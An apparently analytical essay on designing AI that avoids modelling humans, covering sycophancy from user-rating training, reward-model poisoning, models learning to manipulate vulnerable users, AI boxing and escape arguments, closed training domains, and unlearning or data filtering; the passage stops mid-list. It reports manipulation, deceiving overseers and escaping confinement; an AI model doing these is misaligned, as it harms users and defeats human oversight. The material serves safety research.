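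In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard tests had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

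OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so user ratings may not have been the whole cause. But OpenAI had used users' approval to help train the model and then to help decide whether to release it. A check based on approval could hardly detect a model that was too eager for it. The expert testers, who were using a different standard, did notice the problem.

### Bugs and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also assume that the first AGI will contain ordinary programming mistakes, so they want every system similar to the intended design to be safe, in case the builders end up with one of those instead. Their toy example is a flipped plus or minus sign in the objective. This mistake would make a puzzle solver fail at puzzles, but it would make a system with a detailed model of what people value pursue whatever people value least.

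*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a training run in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward. By itself, this would usually have produced nonsense. But the same bug reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model stayed fluent, and the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Raters had instructions to score sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model soon came to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

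Shah found the sign error unconvincing as a path to catastrophe. The scenario requires that builders install a mathematical description of human values in a powerful optimizer and can never correct it, whereas the OpenAI researchers noticed their mistake when the run ended. But errors in learned preferences can be harder to see. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as better. Before this training, one of the models had never preferred the harmful answer in any of the eight subjects tested. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 86–97% of test pairs from the other seven subjects, including law and home safety. Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points.

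Puri and Prakash deliberately caused this error. It spread less to open-ended questions, where the same model preferred the harmful answer in 17% or 37% of pairs, depending on the training subject. A control version that learned to prefer polite medical answers chose the harmful answer in about 10% of the subject tests. Ordinary language models trained on the same harmful pairs also shifted less than the reward models. That is a problem for designs that rely on a learned model of approval, because the reward model trains everything else.

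A system that models people can learn to manipulate them even without a sign error. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", since a system that can predict its overseers' mistakes already has most of what it needs to exploit them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users asking for therapy-style advice would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage the habit, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

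Skills practised on simulated people can work on real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to write for simulated audiences, then tested one model's product descriptions on human participants. Participants preferred the trained model's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The advantage was modest, and the test measured which description people preferred, not whether they could be deceived.

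Kumar and Garrabrant add that if an AI cares about people's values, outsiders have a reason to threaten those people as a way to control it. Shah replied that this can happen only if the AI is aligned with people, and that he would happily accept the risk. He seems right on this point.

### Models that might be minds

A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings inside a computer "mind crime". An AI that models people and then discards the models might commit it on a large scale without anyone noticing.

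According to Arbital's entry on the behaviorist genie, a direct safeguard would require a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation isn't a person. The test would have to have no loopholes and still approve enough harmless computations for the AI to function. An AI that doesn't model people avoids the most obvious cases, though a detailed model of an octopus might raise the same problem. Shah gave mind crime little weight because he expected a civilization that had solved alignment to stop it quickly. He was comparing a temporary wrong with the whole long-run future, so his argument won't satisfy someone who objects to the wrong itself.

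Kumar and Garrabrant's last reason to avoid modeling people is that people are agents, so a system that searches for good ways to predict them might find a method that contains an agent with its own goals. They consider the added risk small, and Shah wasn't convinced there is any.

### Four difficulties

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves list four obstacles, one of which is limited usefulness. Even if a system without a human model could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to turn those abilities into a better future, and giving everyone access wouldn't obviously do it. This is a serious problem for a plan to secure humanity's future, but a smaller one for a single tool. AlphaFold, for example, has no representation of why anyone wants a protein structure, but biologists supply the purpose.

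Another obstacle is that every task contains traces of the people who set it. A transit system exists because people travel, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. The freezer calculation showed how quickly these traces can add up. But the arguments for leaving people out require the system to be ignorant of different things. The audit argument holds only if the system knows little about its reviewers, and passenger counts reveal almost nothing about what impresses a city engineer. The manipulation argument's condition is harder to meet, because years of travel records reveal a lot about people's habits.

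The problem of specifying an objective is harder to avoid. When people write an objective by hand, they usually leave out something they care about, which is why the second system in the table does worse than the first. An AI could turn a vague wish into a precise objective, but it would probably need a model of people to do so. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore leave the job to people, or to systems that don't model people. The table suggests that reviewers would catch many of the resulting errors, since the system can't hide them. The reviewers would then have to correct the objective by hand, perhaps many times, and each correction would leak a little information about what they like.

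Finally, modelling people may give the best performance, especially on tasks that require imitating human thought. The leading general systems all learned from human writing, which supports this worry. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which is evidence against the worry for tasks where fixed rules can score an answer.

### What "close to manipulation" means

In February 2021 Garrabrant and Shah discussed the proposal at length. Garrabrant had come to think that the original essay omitted his best reason.

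Garrabrant still believed that a system that models people might easily start manipulating them. But when he called modelling close to manipulation, he now meant that an overseer would find it hard to tell the two apart. He guessed that after twenty years of serious work, researchers might be able to look inside a superintelligent system and see whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them.

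He therefore wanted to draw the line where overseers could see it. Much thinking about people is harmless, and his rule would forbid that too. The rule works if enough useful thinking is still permitted.

Experiments by Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem. Their manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. When the researchers used another AI to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments tested behaviour, whereas Garrabrant was thinking of inspecting a system's internal workings.

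In a comment on the behaviorist genie, Christiano took the opposite view. He found it hard to imagine being roughly able to control an AI and then losing control because it started thinking about people. He thought that would be a sign of something "deeply wrong" that would probably cause harm some other way. Garrabrant might reply that his rule exists because overseers may fail to notice when something is deeply wrong.

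The line also does not clearly cover decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, which an audience member asked about. A system that understood agents in the abstract might try to manipulate whoever was running it without learning that they were human. Garrabrant found this less frightening than a system that models humans, but still frightening, and he worried that any very powerful system might have to think about agents. Shah would have put the whole subject on the forbidden side.

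### Garrabrant's bet and Shah's

Garrabrant argued that an AI might be able to do advanced science without modelling people, an approach sometimes called STEM AI. He thought such an AI might be safer, and that its science alone might be enough to get humanity through the period of danger from AI. He gave a moderate chance that it would be significantly easier to align, but only a small chance that it would be enough. As an example of how it could be enough, he suggested using it to turn Jupiter into a computer large enough to run a safer kind of AI that needs an enormous amount of computing power, a plan he called silly. He still thought it likely enough that all three claims were true for the idea to deserve a lot of attention.

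Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three claims. He accepted AlphaFold as proof that some science can be done without modeling people, but he would have bet against a system learning scientific reasoning in general that way. Learning to reason from scratch might require something like a rerun of evolution, and learning it from people is far easier. Garrabrant acknowledged that such a search has its own danger, since it could produce a system that reasons in ways nobody understands.

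Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems improved. A science AI somewhat smarter than people couldn't carry out a treacherous turn, because it wouldn't know enough about them. But a vastly smarter one with goals of its own might look for more resources, come across people and learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

Shah and Garrabrant both thought the plan would probably fail, but they disagreed about the alternative. The leading example of that alternative was iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to train an AI on the work of people assisted by earlier AIs. Shah considered it more than a hundred times likelier to succeed than the plan, and he preferred to improve developers' existing approach rather than replace it. Garrabrant wasn't satisfied with any existing plan, so he wanted to try several with different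 risks. Much of their disagreement depends on how well people will be able to oversee advanced AI, which the conversation didn't settle.

### How oversight teaches a system about its overseers

Shah's main technical argument was that how much a system models people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. He suggested rating systems on this from 0 to 10. A system that designs transistors would score low even if people graded its designs, because most of what it learned would be about transistors. A marketing system would score high no matter how its developers trained it.

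Garrabrant replied that it matters what the people grade. If they compare a predicted protein structure with a laboratory measurement, the score is the same whoever does the comparing. But when they read the system's reasoning and mark each step as sensible or suspicious, the marks depend on who is reading, so a system trained on them learns what its overseers find sensible.

Shah accepted this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, a number he admitted making up. In a sales or marketing system it might add 1%, since that system would have to understand people anyway.

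This is an awkward drawback, because many researchers want that kind of feedback for safety. The feedback teaches a system about the people who will audit it, but it also helps to keep the system's reasoning within the range that people can follow. Without it, the system may reason in stranger ways.

Developers could reduce the drawback by reading a system's reasoning without training on what they find, and stopping the system if they see something alarming. If they then rebuilt it, they would again be selecting for reasoning that doesn't alarm them, but more slowly, because they would be making only a few choices between systems.

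### Training on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by software would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers of the leading systems have since trained them on human text. OpenAI says that after ChatGPT's basic training, it trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by other models, then rewards responses on several grounds, including whether they are correct and whether users like them.

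This practice weakens Shah's claim that the task determines how much a system models people. A language model that designs transistors was also trained on an enormous number of marketing emails. The task may affect which knowledge the model uses, but the model acquired that knowledge before anyone gave it the task. Replacing human graders with automatic checks of the results doesn't change that. The success of these models does support his view that it is much easier to learn reasoning from people than from scratch.

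The later training changes which model of humans the system expresses. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes between matching how people behave and matching what they prefer. If a model already writes as people do, rewarding the responses they prefer moves it away from their actual behaviour. Suppose half of people's replies to a question are blunt and half are warm, and training gives warm replies three times the weight. The model will then give warm replies 75% of the time, while people give them 50% of the time. This is the worse direction for the audit argument, because it brings the model's outputs closer to whatever its reviewers reward, including their mistakes. The change in outputs also doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of how people really behave.

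Kumar and Garrabrant thought it best for a system to model people either very well or not at all, so they wanted designers to decide at the start whether it should. Designers who start from a language model have already made that decision by choosing the training text.

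## Closed domains in games, mathematics and science

Designers who want a system with no model of people can train it on something other than human writing. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes such a plan for STEM AI, the approach that Garrabrant and Shah debated. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a model's internal computation, to check that this computation never concerns anything outside the "sandbox" of permitted problems.

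Hubinger judged STEM AI and ten other proposals by the same four criteria, two about safety and two about whether the resulting AI could compete with AI built less carefully.

### STEM AI under four criteria

A training objective is outer aligned if people would like a model that pursued it perfectly. Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails this test, because the best conceivable solver of engineering problems would have the usual instrumental reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, which would bring it into conflict with people. STEM AI could still be safe if developers kept such a solver from forming during training, and he thinks the absence of human models could make that much easier.

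Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues its training objective. Hubinger finds it "somewhat unclear" what developers should do about it, because a model whose thoughts stay inside the sandbox could still create other models whose thoughts aren't confined. Suppose chemists ask a STEM AI for the fastest possible program for finding patterns in reaction data. The best answer may be a general learning program that contains nothing about chemistry. The transparency tools would show the STEM AI thinking about algorithms, which is allowed, and the chemists would then run the new program on whatever data they had.

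Every plan for inner alignment has trouble extending its guarantees to any models that the original model creates, but Hubinger considers this problem especially bad for STEM AI. He sees two options. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or they could allow only "myopic" searches, which judge each output by a fixed standard and ignore its later effects. He thinks leaving people out should help with both, because a model that learns to represent agents is more likely to become one. But neither option deals with the chemists' program. Even a perfectly myopic model would output it, because the program is the best answer to the question.

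A system is training-competitive if a developer with a lead over its rivals could build it without losing that lead. In 2020 this depended on how hard science would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Hubinger could cite early progress on theorem proving and protein folding, and machine learning has since done well at both, although general models now work on the same problems.

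Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger calls this one of STEM AI's biggest obstacles, since the system could work only on technical problems. But he thinks advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything else advanced AI might provide. They might even give the system's owners enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI.

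Hubinger writes that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that can't do alignment research, because its safety comes from never thinking about people, including how to align an AI with them. He worries that STEM AI would make powerful AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. Developers might direct it towards technologies that could help, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), but he doesn't know whether that would work.

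Hubinger probably overstates the limitation, because some alignment research is ordinary mathematics. For example, Benson-Tilsen's overseer scheme depended on the question of how to predict well with limited computing power, which doesn't involve people. A theorem prover could work on that question once someone had stated it precisely, though that is often the hard part. A system that proved theorems about agents would also be learning the subject that Shah wanted to put off limits.

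### Specifying the goal

A chess program can beat every human player and still be harmless because chess is small enough for programmers to specify the goal completely, and because the program has no way to infer that anything exists beyond the board. A domain that meets both conditions is called closed.

The conditions depend on each other, because designers have to specify more when a system can consider more options. "Checkmate the opponent" is a complete goal for a program that can consider only chess moves. A general system with the same goal and knowledge of the outside world can also consider bribing the opponent or copying a better chess program, and the rules of chess don't rank those options.

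Go meets the first condition as well as chess does, since its rules determine the winner of every finished game.

Theorem proving comes close to being a closed domain. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the kernel checks the whole argument. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the loopholes they had to close. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing piece of proof, so the training environment rejects any step that uses it. The researchers also added a similar placeholder, which temporarily marks one part of a proof as finished while the system works on another. Because a system that could use this placeholder freely could "prove" anything, they hid it and ran a final check that each proof relied only on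 Lean's three standard axioms.

Even then, the kernel confirms only that AlphaProof proved the formal statement it received. Somebody has to translate the original question into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. When Hubert and colleagues tested their automatic translator on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it got 60% right on the first try, but only a third in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A wrong translation does little damage during training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it. But a mathematician who wanted an answer to the original question would get a correct proof of a different statement.

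Protein structure prediction also has a clear target, which is to match the atomic positions that laboratories have measured. This target fully defines a good prediction, but not a good medicine. People recognize a cure by its effect on patients, and nobody knows how to define one without referring to patients.

Chip design includes both closed and open problems. Arranging the parts of a finished circuit so that the wires are as short as possible is a small, well-defined problem. Designing a better processor is a much larger one, and its goal depends on what customers want to run, what existing factories can make and what it all costs. Designers could replace the factory with a simulator and ask only for a chip that performs well in simulation. The goal would then be fully specified, but the system could meet it by exploiting errors in the simulator.

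### Inferring an outside world

The second condition is harder to judge, because it depends on what a very capable system could work out from weak clues.

Training does not push a chess program to look for clues about the world beyond the board. It improves the network through many small adjustments, each of which makes it slightly better at chess. Any capacity used to model the outside world would be unavailable for chess, so the adjustments would tend to remove such modelling. The modelling would help only if the network could already use it to interfere with its own training, and the small steps towards that ability bring no benefit. This argument holds only if outside facts are useless for the task. In the freezer example they were useful, so training built a model of them.

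Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story that argues that a superior mind could infer a lot from very little. In a world where the average person is about as clever as today's brightest students, stars begin to brighten and dim at a rate of one signal per second. Over about seven weeks, they deliver 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte. Physicists conclude that the bits form a picture of a place with different physics. The second and third pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, people can predict almost exactly what they will see. Much later, they work out the psychology of the aliens who sent the pictures, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and take over.

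The people in the story stand for an AI, and the slow, dim aliens stand for its developers. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

A computational physicist disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. Two apples falling side by side look like evidence *against* the idea that masses attract, unless the viewer already suspects a planet is below the frame. The physicist also illustrated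 the post with computer-generated images of an apple and a field of grass, made by programs that contained no law of gravity to deduce.

Commenters replied that Yudkowsky had claimed only that relativity would be one hypothesis among several, and that to a mind good enough at mathematics it might seem no more complicated than Newton's theory. They may be right, but the physicist's objection matters more for closed domains. A powerful mind that can list many possible worlds without evidence still needs evidence to choose between them, and it can't plan an escape into a world it hasn't identified. Yudkowsky accepts the principle behind this, writing that a bit can't convey information about anything with which it has exactly zero correlation. The people in his story do so well because the aliens send them pictures of the aliens' world.

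The story also inspired a small test in 2022, when a contest organizer gave forum readers an unexplained file of binary data and two weeks to find the rule behind it. They found it in two days, according to *alien message contest solution*. A short program had generated the file from a queue of numbers. At most steps it took two numbers, x and y, and wrote three new ones: xy + 1, x − y and y − x.

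The organizer counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but also called the puzzle too easy. The file recorded everything the program did, whereas real evidence usually shows a small part of something larger. The file also stored its numbers in a format that most computers use, and one solver wrote in the thread of *contest an alien message* that recognizing the format had saved a lot of time. The solvers benefited from knowledge of the organizer's world that a closed system would not have. The designer of a harder follow-up, *Challenge*, expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one", although a script of similar length had produced it.

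### Inputs from a world of octopus minds

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, proposed a way to guarantee the second condition. In *side channels input versus output* (2022), he argued that developers can prevent an AI built for one task from learning any particular fact about human psychology, viruses or biochemistry if they take two steps.

They would choose training inputs that would be just as likely in a very different universe. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* quotes Davidad's example of a universe where atoms work differently and AI was built by "octopus minds made of organosilicon". Every training step would also be completely determined by the inputs, with no access to clocks, networks or random numbers, and the memory would correct its own errors.

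The argument is a short piece of information theory. Let W be the facts about the outside world, X the training inputs and f the whole training process. If f is deterministic, then

I(W; f(X)) ≤ I(W; X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Octopus-proof inputs reveal nothing about W, so the right-hand side is zero. The trained system f(X) therefore reveals nothing about W either, however clever it is.

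As davidad points out, people who say that computers inevitably leak information are usually thinking of leaks to the outside. Someone in the room can measure a computer's heat, noise and magnetic field, but a mathematical function running inside the computer has no instruments for measuring the room. The function gives the same result wherever anyone computes it correctly.

One objection from commenters was that people choose f as well as X, and f carries traces of their hardware. Computers round decimals, so the order of addition can change the result. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a long sum among eight processors therefore leaves a faint sign of that split in its answer. Davidad replied that binary arithmetic is natural enough for aliens to use it too, and that developers could filter out the more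 peculiar features. His critic answered that each design choice still reveals a few bits of information, and that nobody knows how many an AI would need.

Another worry was that cosmic rays and faulty memory would let in signals from outside. Davidad cited measured rates of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and estimated that training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours, implying 0.0002 to 0.06 faults over the whole run. Any fault would be random and so would carry no useful message. The critics' best remaining point was that processors have often had unexpected flaws, and an unknown one might serve as a makeshift clock. Davidad was willing to "bet the farm" that a careful laboratory could keep an AI from learning any virology this way, but he said that laboratories don't take this care by default.

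Apart from the fault rates, all of this is argument, and nobody in the exchange tried to build the system. Davidad seems to have the stronger case on hardware, because the traces his critics found concern number formats and processor counts, which have little to do with psychology.

The requirement on inputs limits what such a system could be used for. The post that took up davidad's idea claimed that it would not reduce performance, and its author later suggested that human technology would be a safe subject for the system. A critic replied that an AI designing faster processors has to know how present-day factories work, what tools are for sale and what its customers mean by a working processor. None of that would be the same for the octopuses, so only a few very narrow parts of the job would qualify. The author conceded that this might be a big concern but still wanted somebody to test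 how much a confined system could do.

Go passes davidad's test, and he calls self-play in it the perfect example. He also mentions a simulator of rigid objects with randomly generated shapes, which would be more useful to engineers but somewhat riskier. Pure mathematics passes in principle, because facts such as 333 being divisible by 3 are true in every universe. Protein data fails because it depends on how atoms behave and on four billion years of life on Earth.

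Chip design fails as a closed domain in a worse way, because the system itself runs on chips. A protein predictor can learn all of biochemistry without learning anything about computers, whereas a system that designs processors for AI learns how machines like itself work, how much memory they have and perhaps how they fail. It would still have to recognize that this knowledge applies to itself, but it would already have much of what it needs for situational awareness.

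### Textbooks and reasoning

Mathematical truths do not depend on facts about our world, but mathematics textbooks contain information about people. Their authors include word problems about trains and shopkeepers, write "it is easy to see" when they expect the reader to follow a step, and order topics to suit what students find difficult. Developers could delete the trains and shopkeepers, but it would be much harder to remove the information in an author's choices about which theorems are worth proving and which steps are safe to skip. A model trained to predict the next word of such a book becomes more accurate by learning what the author expects of a reader, so this training favours a crude model of people.

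In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that because the rules of logic don't depend on the subject, a system that gets better at reasoning about chemistry also gets better at reasoning about itself. From this they derive a theorem that if a system already has some premises about itself, general improvements in its reasoning never reduce its situational awareness, and large enough improvements increase it. They conclude that no general method can improve a language model's reasoning about the world while provably leaving its reasoning about itself unchanged.

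This position paper by Sahoo and colleagues contains proofs and examples but no experiments, and one of its main examples is faulty. In it, a system starts from the premise that systems trained on human feedback behave as people prefer. It observes that it behaves this way and deduces that it was probably trained on human feedback. That doesn't follow, because a system could behave this way for other reasons. The conclusion may be a good guess, but Sahoo and colleagues present it as a strict deduction.

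Their theorem also depends on the system having some premises about itself. Sahoo and colleagues reasonably assume this of leading language models, which can name their developers. A Go program has no such premises, and better reasoning would not supply them. Sahoo and colleagues say that leaving self-referential text out of the training data wouldn't help, because a system can pick up premises from its interactions with users. That is plausible for a chatbot, but a Go program's only interactions are moves. Their stronger reason is that there is no sharp boundary between reasoning about AI systems in general and reasoning about oneself. This problem applies directly to a system that designs chips for AI.

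The paper gives little reason to worry about a fully closed domain, but more reason to worry about one that lets in a little outside information, because a very good reasoner might need only a few sentences about AI to start modelling the wider world.

### What AlphaZero, AlphaFold and AlphaProof learned from

These three DeepMind systems are common examples of powerful narrow AI, but they differ a great deal in how closed their training was.

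| System | Training material | Human-written text or code in it | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | None | The rules of the game |
| AlphaFold 2 | Measured protein structures, plus the system's own predictions for about 350,000 sequences | None | Measured structures |
| AlphaProof | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, 300,000 steps from human proofs and 80 million formal problems | A great deal | The Lean kernel |

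AlphaZero is the most closed of these systems. People wrote the program that enforces the rules, but the network receives only positions and results, not the program's code. It could learn little about its makers beyond their choice of board size. It would probably fail the other half of davidad's test, because developers rarely make large training runs fully deterministic, but it could learn very little from random variations in timing.

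DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures measured in laboratories. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) describes how DeepMind first trained a network on the archive and used it to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences. DeepMind then kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch on them and the measured structures. According to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*, about 75% of the final training examples were the system's own predictions and 25% were measured structures. The system also searches several large databases of protein sequences for relatives of the protein it is working on.

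AlphaFold's training data contains no human text, but people chose which proteins to measure, and an outsider might infer from their choices that they cared especially about human diseases. The data also includes the sequences of human proteins, so it holds a lot of evidence about human bodies. It holds almost none about human minds, which is what matters for manipulation. AlphaFold therefore fails davidad's test but still serves most of the test's purpose.

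AlphaProof shares a method with AlphaZero. It tries proof steps, searches through the possible continuations and learns from whatever the Lean kernel accepts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a score equivalent to a silver medal.

Hubert and colleagues began by training AlphaProof's network to predict 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematical text. If a token, which is a word or a piece of one, averages four characters, that is more than a trillion characters, or over two million times the size of one picture in Yudkowsky's story. Training went through the material about 50 times. Public code is full of programmers' comments, names, jokes and complaints, and a collection this large almost certainly includes code for training neural networks. AlphaProof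 may therefore have the sort of premises that Sahoo and colleagues' theorem requires, though nothing in its training rewards it for connecting them with itself.

Next, the network learned from about 300,000 individual steps in Mathlib, a library of proofs that people have written in Lean. The stage after that resembles AlphaZero, but it also depended on people's work. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, so a program can reach all the positions it needs by playing itself, but mathematics has no such starting position. Hubert and colleagues collected about a million problems people had written in ordinary language and used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general language model, to turn them into 80 million formal ones. A general model trained on text about the wider world therefore wrote most of the narrow system's exercises.

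Even the sandbox let in a little information from outside. Hubert and colleagues used a real clock to limit the time for each proof step, so whether a slow step succeeded could depend on how fast the computer was running. The search also considered running times when choosing which of two steps with the same result to keep. Davidad's rules forbid this kind of access to a clock, but it is a minor exposure compared with a trillion characters of human writing.

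AlphaProof's only actions are steps in a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel checks, so it has little opportunity to flatter or persuade. On its hardest problems it keeps training while it works, using variants of the problem whose proofs Lean also checks. A safety case based on these limits would be fairly strong, but one based on AlphaProof lacking information about people would not, because its developers never tried to exclude that information.

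A more closed version of AlphaProof might learn from formal statements that a program generated at random. Hubert and colleagues call the early training on human text "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, it also named a lack of training data as one reason AI still struggled with general mathematics. So the developers used human text because it was plentiful and it worked. Their results don't show that a theorem prover needs human text, but a developer without it would have to find another source of problems worth solving, and most random statements are either trivial or uninteresting.

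## Removing knowledge from a trained model and checking that it is gone

Developers who want the benefits of training on human text, but not everything a model learns from it, have several options. They can filter the training data to leave out chosen material. They can use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. They can train on everything while steering the unwanted knowledge into one part of the network, then delete that part. Or they can skip general text and train a small model on a single domain.

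Most researchers who study these methods are worried about misuse. They usually try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, in case a stranger downloads the model and retrains it. A designer who wants a system to know nothing about people has a different aim, but also needs a way to remove knowledge and a way to check that it is gone.

### Unlearning

Unlearning takes little compute because it starts from a model that is already trained. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Training pushes these activations in a random direction when the model reads text about the unwanted topic, and keeps them close to their original values when it reads other text. The model then does badly on questions about the topic and roughly as well as before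 on everything else.

Removed knowledge usually comes back when the model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model slightly after one batch of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards, including ones designed to resist tampering.

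Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning even when that isn't its purpose. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) applied RMU to a version of Qwen3.5, a language model whose weights anyone can download. The model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, it rose to 78.3%. The model probably regained access to knowledge that RMU had left in its weights, rather than learning all that biology again.

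### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the material would be harder to teach to a model that had never learned it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from weapons-related biology papers. That removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept about half of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

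Random guessing on WMDP-Bio should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other presented each option separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

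They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for the full 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although the same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations after training.

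This is a big improvement on several hundred steps, but 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions.

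The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. Filtering alone would therefore not stop a model from using information about its operators if it could find that information by searching the web.

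Removing whole documents is imprecise because unwanted material often appears in small pieces. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, learned some basic French from English pages that quoted it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example as a reason to filter individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using a classifier to mark each medical token. One version left the marked tokens in the model's input but didn't train it to predict them. The more thorough version replaced them with a placeholder.

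The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their knowledge of biology fell slightly, and their knowledge of other subjects didn't noticeably change. Restoring their medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as restoring it in a model treated with RMU.

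Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, so by that measure filtering was more effective on larger models. But larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to close the gap. A result from a small model may therefore overstate the relative amount of retraining needed to restore a large one.

### Putting knowledge where it can be deleted

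Filtering removes only the hazardous text that the classifier detects, and setting the classifier to detect more of it also discards more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when O'Brien's classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that developers let the model learn the material but control where in the network it is stored. Training calculates a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of that parameter's next adjustment. Developers can set some of these gradients to zero so that a given piece of text changes only one region of the network.

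Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they took these steps:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, they let only the reserved part change.
3. When it read an article labelled as something else, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
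4. They left most of the other articles unlabelled and trained on them normally.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

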